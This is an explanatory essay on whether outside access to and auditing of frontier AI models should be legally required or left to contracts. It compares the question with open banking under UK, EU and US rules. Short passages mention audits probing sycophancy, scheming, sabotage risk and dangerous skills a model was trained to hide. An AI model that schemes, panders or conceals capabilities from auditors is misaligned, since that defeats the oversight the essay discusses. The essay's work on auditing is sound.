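# Should outside access to and auditing of powerful AI systems be required by law or left to the market?

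## Access, audits and the two ways of arranging them

A small number of companies build the world's most capable AI systems, and outsiders need a company's permission to examine its system more closely than an ordinary customer can. When that permission goes to an organisation that is neither the developer nor a government body, it is called third-party access. Such organisations use it to test what a system can do, check whether a company keeps its safety promises, or do their own research. Most of this access has depended on goodwill and private contracts, but legislators have begun to change that. In July 2026, Illinois enacted a law that requires large developers to have a yearly independent audit from 2028 (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*). In September, California chose to approve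 outside verifiers without requiring any developer to hire one.

### What the developer holds

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are familiar examples. Definitions differ on borderline cases. US state laws define frontier models as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a new auditing profession, defines them by performance and includes any general-purpose model or system no more than a year behind the best.

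A model is a very large collection of numbers, called its weights. Training adjusts them little by little until the model produces useful text or code. The weights are stored as a file, and anyone who has a copy can run the model, retrain it and remove its safeguards. The developer cannot recall the copy. Some developers publish their weights anyway. When a developer keeps them private, outsiders send text to the developer's machines and receive text back, through either a chat window or an API, which lets one computer system request data or services from another.

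Much stays hidden from the tester in that exchange. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) distinguish the model from the system, which is the model plus the safety filters, data feeds and interface that a company wraps around it. When a request is refused, a tester cannot tell whether the model or a filter refused it. The tester also may not know which model answered, because providers under heavy load sometimes substitute a weaker version without notice, according to Brundage and colleagues. Models that a company runs only for its own staff never appear at the public interface. Outsiders depend largely on the "system card", a report that developers often publish with a new model, for information about these matters. Some system cards mention outside testers without naming them.

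Developers have reasons for secrecy beyond avoiding embarrassment. Cen and Alur (2024) observe in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the stronger an auditor's access, the closer the auditor comes to being able to rebuild the system from scratch. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) report in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that people have used even ordinary APIs to extract training data and to train imitations. Even an honest auditor who requests closer access is therefore asking for something that a rival or a thief would want.

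### Levels of access

Shevlane (2022), in *Structured access*, proposed controlled, arm's-length interaction with AI systems as a middle course between publishing a model and keeping it entirely private, and noted that governments could regulate who gets this access. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, asked what access outside researchers would need. They drew up a taxonomy of access, reviewed earlier studies to see which kinds researchers had used most, and interviewed AI researchers about their work. They found that lack of access often held research back, but that the access people needed varied greatly between research areas. They proposed a "research API" that would give researchers deeper access than customers get. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, added the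 question of who receives access. They described an access decision as settling which groups of people can reach which parts of a model, and what they may do with them.

Most people now describe levels of access in terms that *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) took from software testing. The shallowest level is black-box access, where the outsider can only send inputs and see outputs. That is enough to find out, for example, whether a model that screens job applicants scores the same CV differently when only the name changes. The tester submits many matched pairs and compares the scores. Black-box testing cannot show that a fault is absent, because nobody can try every input.

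Grey-box access also gives testers a partial view of the model's inner workings. The developer might reveal the probability that the model gave to each possible next word, or some of the activity in its inner layers. If a model refuses to explain how to make a poison, for example, a tester can use the probabilities to see how close it came to complying, which the reply alone would not reveal.

White-box access lets an outsider inspect a model's weights and all its internal activity, and retrain the model. Casper and colleagues illustrate its value with sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. With black-box access, the auditor can only hold conversations and look for pandering. With white-box access, the auditor can train a small program to predict from the model's internal activity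 whether a user has said they are conservative or liberal. If the program fails, the model probably has no record of the user's politics to pander to. This isn't proof, because a better program might succeed, but it is stronger evidence than a run of harmless chats. By retraining the model, the auditor can also check whether a dangerous skill that the developer trained it to hide comes back after a few new examples.

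An auditor can't answer some questions by examining the model alone, such as whether its training data included child-abuse material or whether the company fixed a fault that its own testers reported. For these, the auditor needs outside-the-box access, meaning access to training data, code, logs, documents and staff. Researchers have found child-abuse material in widely used training datasets.

An auditor can have white-box access without receiving a copy of the model's weights. Casper and colleagues describe a "de facto" version in which the auditor sends analyses to run on the developer's machines and receives the results. The developer can also host the auditor on its premises, which is how nuclear inspectors already work. An outside assessor who works inside the developer's offices or systems for a period is called an embedded evaluator.

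Researchers define the access labels differently. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, count reading a model's written-out reasoning as black-box access, while Brundage and colleagues class it as grey-box. Hurel and colleagues include training data in white-box access, but Casper's group classes it as "outside-the-box" access. A contract or statute that promises "white-box access" therefore guarantees little unless it lists what that access includes.

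Audits depend on more than the depth of access. Charnock and colleagues rightly treat information about the model and time to work as separate from access to the model itself, since two evaluators had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* records a firm academic consensus that deeper access permits more scrutiny. This is generally true, but Goyal and colleagues found in experiments that the benefit depends on the task.

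### Evaluation, audit and research access

Evaluation and auditing are different jobs, but people often use the two words interchangeably. In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a voluntary pledge after a meeting with President Trump. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* quotes one of the pledge's promises, which was to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on safety practices.

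An evaluation measures what a model can do or how it behaves. Several non-profits specialise in this work. METR measures how well AI can carry out substantial general-purpose tasks, Apollo Research looks for scheming, where a model secretly pursues aims its developer did not intend, and SecureBio tests for knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. Irregular, a company, focuses on hacking ability. Governments also run evaluations. According to Hurel and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has tested models before release under voluntary agreements. Both countries belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose ten members are working towards common methods.

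An audit checks a developer's claims and practices against a stated standard and ends in a reported conclusion. It may not involve testing the model. An auditor could read incident logs and interview staff to establish whether a company ran the safety tests that its own policy requires. Whether the company passes such an audit doesn't establish whether its model behaves well. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that frontier auditing in their full sense did not yet exist. The closest example they could cite was METR's review of a report by Anthropic on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. Large commercial firms are now entering the field. In September, for example, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consultancy Accenture.

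Financial auditors can give an opinion on a company's accounts because accounting has rules for what correct accounts look like. AI has far fewer such rules, and the UK AI Security Institute considers the science too young for an evaluation to certify that a system is safe. A legislature can therefore require tests of developers' models or audits of whether developers followed their own procedures, but it would struggle to set a pass mark for safety.

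Research access differs from both because the researchers choose the question. A university group or civil-society organisation may want to study something that no developer commissioned and no standard covers. Special treatment sometimes spoils the work. As Brundage and colleagues point out, a researcher who wants to know whether a company catches misuse across many accounts has to look like an ordinary user, and so may have to break the terms of service. Such researchers need deep enough access to do the work and protection from legal threats or losing their accounts, and a law that requires an annual audit provides neither.

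### Five questions to ask of any regime

In a market-led regime, access and audits rest on contracts, commercial incentives and voluntary pledges. In a mandated regime, the law requires the holder to give access or undergo an audit. The five questions below apply equally to a bank's customer records and to an AI model. The answers describe the pure form of each regime, which rarely occurs.

| Question | Market-led regime | Mandated regime |
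|---|---|---|
| Who may demand access? | Nobody; outsiders ask and the holder decides | Whoever the law names |
| To what? | Whatever the contract lists | Whatever the law or the regulator lists |
| On whose terms? | Those of the side that can more easily walk away | The legislature's or the regulator's |
| Who pays? | Whoever agrees to | Whoever the law charges |
| Who may publish? | Whoever the contract permits | Whoever the law permits or orders to |

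Kalkar and colleagues find that frontier AI companies largely control what evaluators assess, who does the testing, who pays and what the public gets to read. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, described much the same practice in 2025, saying that developers bring in outside assessors at the times and depths they judge most likely to yield useful results. This may well be sensible engineering, but it also means that a developer can deny an evaluator who displeases it access to the next model. METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models gives it a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies.

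The question about terms is the easiest to overlook, because taking part in an evaluation can be mistaken for having a say in how it is run. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 international test of AI agents. Kenya's AI safety institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing for the test and translated data into Kiswahili, and its staff are listed as authors on the report. But Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and no document shows Kenya running a model. The paper defines independent evaluators as those who can choose their targets without the provider's approval, publish freely, continue their work across model releases, and probe hard without risking their access.

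Real regimes mix the two forms. The Illinois law requires an audit but has the developer hire the auditor. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it are presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act and must use outside evaluators if they can find qualified ones. California regulates the verifiers and leaves demand for them to the market. It therefore makes more sense to ask which of the five answers the law has fixed than whether a regime as a whole is mandated.

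### Why open banking

Writers on AI oversight tend to use financial auditing as their model, and it offers many lessons about how auditors lose their independence. It is less useful for choosing between law and contract, because the major economies all require listed companies to have their accounts audited, which leaves no voluntary system of similar size to compare. Open banking, in which a bank shares a customer's data with another firm, such as a budgeting app, at the customer's request, does allow that comparison. Britain and the EU required banks to share the data, while the United States long left it to private agreements between banks and data aggregators, firms such as Plaid that collect customers' data from many banks and pass it to apps. The data and the banks' reluctance to share it were much the same on both sides of the Atlantic, and both approaches have left a long public record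 of prices, disputes and delays. The comparison with AI is limited, because bank records differ from model weights and a bank's customer has a claim to the data that no outsider has to a model.

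## Britain and the EU: bank data opened by law

A bank has records of its customers' wages, rent and overdrafts. For most of the history of banking, only the customer's own bank could use those records to decide whom to lend to and at what price, while rivals had to guess. Britain and the European Union both set out to end that advantage by law, with measures that took effect on 13 January 2018.

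### The order and the directive

The British measure grew out of a competition inquiry by the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which can investigate a whole market and impose remedies on the firms in it. In August 2016 the CMA concluded that older and larger banks did not have to compete hard enough for customers, and that smaller and newer ones found it difficult to grow. Only about 3% of personal customers changed bank in a year. Many could not tell whether they would gain by moving, because the cost of an account depended on how they used it, and the bank held the record of that use. A comparison service with access to the record could do the calculation for them. The CMA's *Open banking revolution moves closer*, which announced the final order in February 2017, estimated that the whole package of remedies could save overdraft users an average of £180 a year and other account holders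 £92.

The order covered the nine largest current-account providers in Great Britain and Northern Ireland, among them Barclays, HSBC, Lloyds, NatWest and Nationwide. It required them to let customers share account data with authorised firms, and to carry out payments that customers requested through those firms. This duty would achieve little if each bank could choose its own format, so the CMA also made the nine banks set up and pay for a body, now called Open Banking Limited, to agree common standards. The CMA (2016) proposed in October that financial technology companies ("fintechs") and smaller banks would sit on the steering group with the nine, and that the banks would have to appoint a trustee with a mandate from the CMA.

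The EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), which dates from 2015, reached much further, applying to banks across the Union. It gave authorised third parties the right to read a customer's payment account and start payments from it, with the customer's permission. But a directive only sets goals, which each member state then writes into its own law, and PSD2 left the design of the APIs to the market. In *Customer Data Access and Fintech Entry*, Babina, Bahaj and colleagues (2024) classified the open-banking policies of 168 countries and found that regulators in East Asia tended to do the reverse, publishing detailed technical standards but letting banks decide whether to take part. In Europe, industry groups wrote the specifications, and a firm that wanted to serve the whole EU had to cope with several of them and with each bank's way of applying them.

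Britain was still an EU member in 2018, so its banks came under both measures. It kept PSD2's rules in domestic law after Brexit. Even with a common standard and a trustee, the nine banks took years to finish. Six had met every requirement by January 2023, five years after the launch, according to the case page for the CMA's *Retail banking market investigation*. That June, the CMA wrote to Bank of Ireland about its delay in delivering one of the last items, a way for customers to set up automatic transfers between their own accounts.

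### One request from start to finish

A firm that wants to offer an app showing a customer's accounts at several banks needs a regulator's permission before the app can approach any bank. The regulator is the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) in Britain and the national authority of the firm's home country in the EU. It checks the firm's security and requires it to hold insurance. In Britain the firm can then enrol in Open Banking Limited's directory, which helps banks confirm that a request comes from a licensed company. In August 2026 Open Banking Limited counted 326 regulated providers, of which 238 were third parties and the rest banks and other account providers. Only 140 of the 326 had a product that customers were using.

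The customer chooses a bank from a list in the app. The app shows which data it is requesting and why, then sends the customer to the bank's website or mobile app. The customer logs in there as usual, with two proofs of identity such as a fingerprint and a registered phone, picks the accounts to share and approves the request. The bank sends the customer back to the app with a one-time code, which the app exchanges for an access token.

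The token is a string of characters that the app attaches to every later request. The bank uses it to identify which customer agreed to share which data with which firm. The bank's API returns a fixed set of fields, such as the balance, a dated list of transactions, standing orders and direct debits. The app never receives the customer's password and cannot read anything outside the agreed fields. If the customer withdraws consent, the token stops working.

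Before the mandate, apps could already get much the same data through screen scraping. The customer gave the app their banking password, and the app logged in as the customer and copied the figures from the page. Babina and colleagues list the drawbacks of this practice as security risks, poor privacy, inefficiency and unreliability. As well as creating access, the mandate replaced a crude and unlimited form of it, which banks could not easily control, with a narrower one that they could check.

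The rules also set out who is liable when something goes wrong. If money leaves an account through a third party's service without the customer's authority, the bank must refund the customer. It can then recover the money from the third party if the third party was at fault. A firm that leaks or misuses the data it collects is liable under data-protection law.

Third parties pay nothing for access. Under PSD2 a bank may not require a contract before it answers a licensed firm's request, so it has no chance to negotiate a price. The reason goes back to the CMA's finding. Many of the firms that ask for data compete with the bank that holds it, and a bank free to set its own price could set one high enough to keep them out. The banks bear the cost of providing access and presumably recover some of it from their customers.

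### Use, reliability and cost

British use has grown quickly, as figures from Open Banking Limited for the nine banks and the services connected to them show.

| Monthly figure | July 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| User connections | 15.16 million | 18.81 million |
| Requests to banks' APIs | 2.04 billion | 2.81 billion |
| Payments | 29.89 million | 40.16 million |
| of which automatic transfers between a customer's own accounts | 4.26 million | 7.73 million |

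In the first row, a person who uses two apps counts as two connections, because Open Banking Limited cannot match customers across brands. It nevertheless described the July 2025 total as nearly one in three UK adults. UKTN's *One in five consumers and businesses use open banking, report finds* (2025) gives a lower figure from the same organisation for March 2025, up from one in 17 in 2021. The growth in use is more certain than its level, although connections fell by 4.2% between May and June 2026.

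Payments are now the faster-growing use of open banking. Payment Expert's *UK Open banking hits 16 million users with VRPs around the corner* (2025) reports a 53% rise in a year, which the FCA credited to growing interest among consumers and businesses in paying directly from one account to another. The total is still small, at forty million payments a month, or about 1% of all payments people and businesses make in Britain.

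The APIs mostly work. In September 2026 they were available 99.51% of the time on average, equivalent to about three and a half hours of downtime that month. Open Banking Limited also recorded that 0.48% of requests failed, or roughly 14 million out of 2.9 billion. A failure matters more to a shopper waiting at a checkout than to a budgeting app, which can try again a minute later.

There is less public information about cost. The nine British banks had to pay for the standards body as well as their own systems. The European Commission's 2023 evaluation of PSD2 estimated EU banks' one-off cost of building the interfaces at about €2.2 billion.

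The CMA set out to make the big banks compete harder, and none of these numbers measures that. Millions of people could use budgeting apps while the big banks competed as weakly as before. To find out whether the mandate brought in new competitors, researchers have to compare places or firms it covered with others it did not.

### Whether the law brought in competitors

Babina and colleagues made two such comparisons in a 2025 paper in the *Journal of Financial Economics*. The first, between countries, used venture-capital investment in fintech start-ups as a sign of new entry and looked at how it changed when a government adopted an open-banking policy. Governments did so in different years, so countries that had not yet acted could be compared with those that had. The main sample covers 21 countries with good investment data, from 2011 to 2021. The calculation removes lasting differences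 between countries and anything that affected a whole region in a given year, and adjusts for how much venture capital each country attracted outside fintech.

After adoption, the number of fintech deals rose by about 36% (0.31 log points) and the money invested well over doubled (0.87 log points). The median country in the sample had 19 fintech deals worth $89 million in a year, so the estimates imply about seven more deals and another $125 million annually.

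The result held up under several checks. Investment was not already rising before the policies passed, as it would have been if governments had simply legislated where fintech was booming. Repeating the analysis as if each policy had come five years earlier showed no effect. There was also no effect on investment in companies dealing in digital assets such as cryptocurrency, which have little use for bank records, whereas investment in alternative lenders rose strongly.

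This is good evidence that open-banking policy attracts investment, but weaker evidence that compulsion does. At least 11 of the 21 countries took their policy from PSD2, so the study covers far fewer separate decisions than countries, and it weights the countries under the directive as a single observation. In the wider dataset, 12% of the governments that had decided by October 2021 whether to make sharing compulsory left banks free not to share. A separate analysis of compulsory sharing found signs that it drove the result, but this is reported as tentative because the sample is so small. The investment also arrived soon after the laws passed, often before customers could share anything, so it shows what investors expected to happen.

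The second comparison, between individual firms, is more convincing. In 2017 a separate British scheme began requiring nine large banks to share the records of small and medium-sized firms with other lenders, if the firm agreed. The records covered current accounts, loan repayments and company credit cards. Only firms with an annual turnover below £25 million qualified. A firm with a turnover of £24 million has much in common with one at £26 million, so firms on either side of the limit could be compared before and after the scheme began.

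Firms below the cutoff became 1.36 percentage points more likely to borrow from a new lender in a given year, an increase of about a quarter on the average of 5.3%. The effect appeared only among customers of the banks that had to share data, as one would expect if the shared data caused it. It was clearest for non-bank lenders, and firms that found one went on to pay less interest.

However, the gains went to firms that had borrowed before. Firms that had never borrowed saw no effect, although policymakers often hope that shared data will help such customers. The paper attributes this to selection. When a new lender can read firms' accounts, it competes for those that look healthy and can more easily avoid the rest. Customers who refuse to share may also suffer, because lenders may suspect them of hiding poor finances. In the paper's economic model, fitted to British data, even these customers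 end up better off, since more lenders enter the market and many people refuse simply because they value their privacy. But that result depends on the model's assumptions, and nobody has observed it directly.

The evidence for ordinary consumers is only suggestive. In a 2020 FCA survey, 8.6% of those who knew whether they used such services had a budgeting, savings or similar app that relied on open banking, and 5.5% used open banking to get credit. Users of the budgeting and savings apps knew more about money than other people, but people who know more about money may be more inclined to download such an app.

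### The case that it has underdelivered

Critics can accept all of this and still consider the results modest for a decade of regulation. The economics consultancy Oxera has described open banking's "unmet potential". The legal scholar Giuseppe Colangelo, who drew lessons from the EU for American regulators in *Open Banking Goes to Washington* (2024), found PSD2's results mixed.

Much of the criticism concerns banks' incentives. A bank that must build and maintain an API and let rivals use it for free has little to gain from doing the job well, and good reason to do only what the rule requires. A regulator can forbid a bank to refuse requests, but it will struggle to forbid slow responses, confusing screens or unnecessary login pages, any of which may cause a customer to give up.

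Europe's experience fits this account. The law firm Matheson, in *PSD3 and PSR published*, lists inconsistent national implementation and uneven open-banking performance among PSD2's persistent problems. The directive's design is partly to blame, because it created a duty without a common standard or a single body to enforce it. The British scheme had both, which may be one reason its APIs now perform well. The comparison suggests that how well a mandate works depends heavily on the institutions around it.

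Britain's variable recurring payments offer a cleaner test of the argument about incentives. They let a customer give a firm standing permission to take payments of varying size within agreed limits. The CMA required the nine banks to support them for "sweeping", which means moving money between a customer's own accounts, for instance to pay off an overdraft from savings. It did not require them for payments to other businesses, such as an energy supplier, so those needed a commercial agreement on price. Monthly sweeping payments reached 7.73 million in June 2026. The first commercial rollout had still not happened in December 2025, nearly eight years after open banking began. The Payments Association's *The state of open banking payments in the UK in 2026* still lists uncertainty about pricing as a barrier for payment companies.

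Critics can cite this episode as evidence that banks will not go beyond the legal minimum while it earns them nothing, and that a price would have given them a reason to. Defenders can answer that the banks were always free to agree a price and took years to do so, while the service required by law reached millions of payments a month. I think the defenders have the stronger argument, at least on timing, but it does not follow that access to every service should be free.

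The legal minimum also gives a licensed newcomer access to every bank without having to persuade each one, which no price can guarantee. For example, *AI's Back Door to Finance* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the American companies Perplexity and Plaid launched an AI service for analysing personal finances in 17 European countries, using the access that open-banking rules provide.

A mandate can go badly even when the government writes detailed standards, as Australia's did. Its Consumer Data Right began in banking in July 2020 and covered mortgages, savings and other loans as well as everyday accounts. In a 2024 review commissioned by the Australian Banking Association, the consultancy Accenture estimated that banks had spent about A$1.5 billion on the scheme since 2018, yet only 0.31% of bank customers had an active data-sharing arrangement at the end of 2023. The banks had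 an interest in a high cost estimate, but the government also accepted that the scheme was falling short and announced a reset in August 2024. Australians found the consent process cumbersome, and apps could still use screen scraping instead. The scheme also let apps read data but not start payments, which is the use that has grown fastest in Britain.

### Where the law stands in late 2026

Britain is moving from a remedy aimed at nine banks to a general power to require data sharing. The Data (Use and Access) Act, which became law in June 2025, lets ministers create "smart data" schemes by regulation, in banking or other sectors such as energy, and specify who must share what with whom. The Act opens no data until ministers make those regulations. The regulations can let data holders charge fees, so a future scheme need not offer free access as the 2018 one did.

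A new organisation, for now called the Future Entity, should take over as the main standard-setter for British open banking. Open Banking Limited describes the new body's design as industry-led, and the steering group for the design work gained an independent chair, Ez Britton, in September 2026. The industry has a larger role than it had in 2016, when the CMA told the banks what to build and wrote the trustee's mandate.

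The EU plans to tighten its rules for payment accounts by replacing PSD2 with a third directive, PSD3, and a Payment Services Regulation. A regulation applies directly in every member state, which should reduce the national differences that caused problems under PSD2. According to Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026), the new text strengthens third-party access and enforcement against prohibited obstacles to it. Banks will also have to offer a dashboard where customers can see and withdraw their permissions.

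The Commission proposed the package in June 2023, and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its position in late October 2026. The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026) reports that the European Parliament's economic committee has since backed the regulation by 45 votes to two, with a vote of the full Parliament provisionally scheduled for 14 December. If the EU publishes the text in early 2027, the open-banking changes will take effect between November 2028 and January 2029, more than five years after the proposal.

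The attempt to go beyond payment accounts has failed. Alongside the payments package, the Commission proposed a Financial Data Access Regulation (FiDA) to give customers the same kind of right over savings, investments, insurance and pensions. FiDA would have let data holders charge reasonable compensation, a concession to the complaint about incentives. The Commission estimated, in a figure Nolan cites, that opening this data would bring benefits of between €4.6 billion and €12.4 billion a year.

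On 4 November 2026 the European Commission announced in its *Commission work programme 2027* (2026) that it would withdraw FiDA, along with other proposals that lacked enough support in Parliament and Council. According to Domain Brief's *Die EU-Kommission will den Entwurf zum Zugang zu Finanzdaten zurückziehen* (2026), the Commission's reasons were that the negotiators had not met since June 2025 and that no majority in the Council was in sight. Interfax-Ukraine's *За відмови ЄС від законопроєкту FIDA рушійними силами Open Finance стануть ринок* (2026) reports that governments had disagreed about whether to limit access for companies such as Google, Meta and Apple, and that financial firms feared the cost. It gives the first half of 2027 as the expected date of the formal withdrawal.

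IT Finanzmagazin's *EU will bei FIDA den Stecker ziehen* (2026) reports that banks and insurers welcomed the decision, while fintechs warned of new data silos. Both sides say their position protects Europe's independence from American technology companies. BVR, Germany's association of cooperative banks, argues in *Neustart für Open Finance* that FiDA would have given those companies access, and it wants the market to build on giroAPI, a data-sharing standard that German banks are developing. Nolan expects the opposite result. He argues that a technology giant with hundreds of millions of users can negotiate access with each financial institution, while a small European rival may not be able to. Europe will now test these predictions, because access to most savings, insurance and pension data will depend on private agreements, as access to bank account data long has in the United States.

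## The United States: bank data shared by contract

By the time Britain and the EU ordered banks to open up customer data, Americans had been sharing their bank data with apps for nearly twenty years. No working mandate required American banks to help, so the apps relied on screen scraping, which meant logging in with the customer's password and copying the data. The European rules were meant to replace this practice.

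### From passwords to a common standard

A bank designs its web pages for people, so a scraping program needs separate instructions for each bank, such as where to type the password, which table lists the transactions, and how the bank writes its dates. When the bank redesigns a page, the program fails until someone rewrites the instructions. The United States has roughly 9,000 banks and credit unions, far more than a start-up could write and maintain instructions for. The program also has to store the password to log in the next day.

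Data aggregators took over that work. An aggregator builds and maintains one connection to each bank, then sells many apps access to all of them through a single API. Yodlee began doing this in 1999. Plaid, founded in 2013, made the connections easy for app developers to add and grew along with apps such as Venmo, which people use to pay friends.

The Congressional Research Service's *Access to Consumer Financial Data* (2025) explains that under federal privacy law, a bank generally may not pass private customer information to an unaffiliated firm without giving the customer notice and a chance to object, but customers may direct that their own data be shared. An app therefore needed the customer's consent, but with the customer's password it could get the data without the bank's consent.

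Banks disliked this for good reasons. A bank saw only a login with the correct password, so it could not tell which app wanted the data or limit that app to the balance instead of the whole account. Banks could block the aggregator's computers, but doing so was unpopular. In 2019 the bank PNC tightened its login security, which cut many of its customers off from Venmo. PNC may well have been protecting them, but it also pointed them to Zelle, a competing payment service that it owns with other large banks.

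The larger banks offered aggregators access through an API if they stopped using customers' passwords. Under these contracts, the customer approves the connection on the bank's own site and the aggregator receives an access token, much as in Britain. JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, signed such a contract in 2017 with Intuit, which owned the budgeting app Mint, and another in 2018 with Plaid.

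If every bank had designed its own API, aggregators would have had nearly as much to maintain as before. In October 2018 a group of banks, aggregators and fintechs founded the Financial Data Exchange (FDX), a non-profit that publishes a common standard for the names and formats of data fields and the steps by which a customer gives consent. FDX says its standard served 94 million customer accounts by autumn 2024. But it cannot make a bank adopt the standard, and it does not set prices.

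The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer finance, estimated that more than 100 million Americans had given third parties access to their accounts by 2024 (*Personal Financial Data Rights Reconsideration*, 2025). That is close to two in five adults, at least as high a share as in Britain. The two counts are not strictly comparable, because the American one includes anyone who has ever granted such access. Even so, it is hard to argue that the lack of a mandate kept Americans from using these services.

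But the law had some influence on the American market. Congress had provided for a right to this data in 2010, and the Congressional Research Service notes that some firms began offering open banking partly because they expected regulation. A bank that signed a contract in 2018 knew that a later rule might impose harsher terms.

### What contracts settled, and the fight over price

Contracts and a shared standard dealt fairly well with the technical problem, at least at the big banks. Smaller banks have been slower to build APIs, which are relatively more expensive for them, and scraping has continued at those banks.

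Private agreements did less to settle who pays when something goes wrong. British law sets this for every bank and third party. American banks and aggregators have to divide the losses in each contract, under federal rules on electronic payments and credit cards that predate open banking.

Price was rarely an issue for years because banks gave aggregators free access. In the summer of 2025, JPMorgan told aggregators that it would begin charging. According to an internal JPMorgan memo, which CNBC obtained and Al Bayan summarised in *«جيه بي مورغان» يتهم شركات التكنولوجيا المالية بالضغط على أنظمته*, the bank's systems received 1.89 billion data requests in June 2025, only 13% of them directly prompted by customers. Britain's nine largest banks together received slightly more requests the following month. Plaid accounted for more than half of JPMorgan's requests and faced new charges of up to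 $300 million a year.

Those figures work out to less than three cents a request, but Plaid makes so many requests that the bill would still have been large.

JPMorgan complained that aggregators were loading its systems with traffic that no customer had asked for. According to the memo, they were using much of it to analyse users' behaviour, develop services and collect data for commercial purposes. The 13% figure proves less than the bank suggested, because a count of requests does not distinguish those that users want from those that serve only the aggregator. For example, a budgeting app that checks a balance overnight to warn its user of an overdraft is making a request that the user wants but did not start.

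The banks' trade groups defended the charges by arguing that maintaining a secure API costs money, that companies in other industries charge for theirs, and that aggregators earn revenue from the data. Two fintech trade associations and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz argued that existing law already forbade the charges and that they would leave consumers with less choice.

JPMorgan's proposed prices give some support to the fintechs' case. The Congressional Research Service reports that the highest fees were for companies focused on payments. Banks earn money whenever a customer pays by card, and an app that moves money directly from a bank account takes that business away. A bank that only wanted to recover the cost of answering requests would have little reason to charge a payment app more than a budgeting app for the same data. JPMorgan could reply that payments lead to fraud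 claims and disputes that balance checks don't, but nobody outside the bank can check how much of the difference this explains. When the CFPB reopened the subject in August 2025, it had to ask the public how much it costs a bank to answer a request.

In September 2025, JPMorgan and Plaid announced a new agreement that included "a pricing structure", but they did not publish the prices. Plaid's contracts with its own customers did not change. In November, CNBC reported that JPMorgan had also reached paid agreements with Yodlee, Morningstar and Akoya, and that the four companies made more than 95% of the data requests JPMorgan received. JPMorgan had accepted less than it first asked for, and the aggregators had won concessions on how it would handle their requests.

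The market produced an agreement within months, without cutting customers off. JPMorgan also had something to lose, since millions of its customers used the apps. But the bank decided to charge for the data, and the two companies bargained over the amount. Plaid could not get a JPMorgan customer's records from another bank. Similarly, if an AI developer shuts out an evaluator, the evaluator cannot study that developer's model at a rival company. Because the terms are secret, a small aggregator cannot know whether it pays more than Plaid does.

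The timing also suggests that the value of a legal rule depends partly on whether the regulator defends it. A federal regulation already banned these fees, but JPMorgan's demand became public only after the CFPB told a court in May 2025 that it considered its own regulation unlawful.

### Section 1033, a mandate that never took hold

The regulation is based on the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis and which also created the CFPB. Section 1033 of the Act gives consumers a right to the information that a financial company holds about their accounts, "subject to rules" that the CFPB would write. The section does not mention fees or specify which outsiders may request this information on a consumer's behalf.

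The CFPB began work on the rule in 2016 and finished it in October 2024, according to Mondaq's *Open Banking Regulation In 2026*. The rule covered credit cards and everyday payment accounts at banks with at least $850 million in assets, and some nonbank companies. These institutions would have to provide, through an API, 24 months of transactions, the account's terms, and the details needed to start a payment. A third party could use the data only as reasonably needed for the service the customer chose, and could collect it for at most a year. Banks could not satisfy the rule by letting apps scrape their websites. The largest had until April 2026 to comply and the smallest until April 2030.

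The rule also barred banks from charging either the consumer or the third party. The CFPB reasoned at the time that fees "would obstruct the data access right that Congress contemplated". The same concern had led Europe to make access free.

On the day the CFPB finished the rule, Forcht, a Kentucky bank, and two banking associations sued in federal court in Kentucky. The CFPB came under new leadership when President Trump returned to office in January 2025, and by May it was siding with the banks. A fintech trade association joined the case to defend the rule in the agency's place. In July, after JPMorgan's plans had become public, the CFPB said it would rewrite the rule instead of abandoning it.

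The CFPB's notice of August 2025 reopened four subjects: fees, data security, privacy, and who may make a request for a consumer. The last has had less attention than fees but could matter more. The statute extends the consumer's right to "an agent, trustee, or representative". The 2024 rule treated any app that followed its consent procedures as a representative. The CFPB asked whether the word should cover only those with a fiduciary duty, meaning a legal obligation to put the consumer's interests first. Few apps accept such a duty, so under that reading most would lose any legal claim to the data, regardless of what the rule said about fees.

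On 29 October 2025 the Kentucky court suspended the compliance dates and barred the CFPB from enforcing the rule until the agency finished reconsidering it. The court found that the CFPB had probably exceeded its powers and acted arbitrarily. Both the CFPB and the fintech association appealed. Bloom Credit's *Where Section 1033 Actually Stands* (2026) reports that the appeals court paused the case in March 2026 to wait for the new rule. The deadline for the largest banks passed on 1 April without effect, because the 2024 rule is still on the books but nobody can enforce it.

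The replacement has also been slow. In December 2025 the CFPB reportedly considered issuing a rule without the usual public comment because it expected to run out of money. It then received more funding and, according to Cooley's *Reports Suggest CFPB Plans Full Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking for Open Banking Rewrite*, returned to the ordinary procedure. Skipping public comment would have been risky because, according to Bloomberg Government's *CFPB Likely to Take Quicker Route in Revising Open Banking Rule*, all ten of the banks' complaints against the 2024 rule alleged breaches of the law on how agencies make rules.

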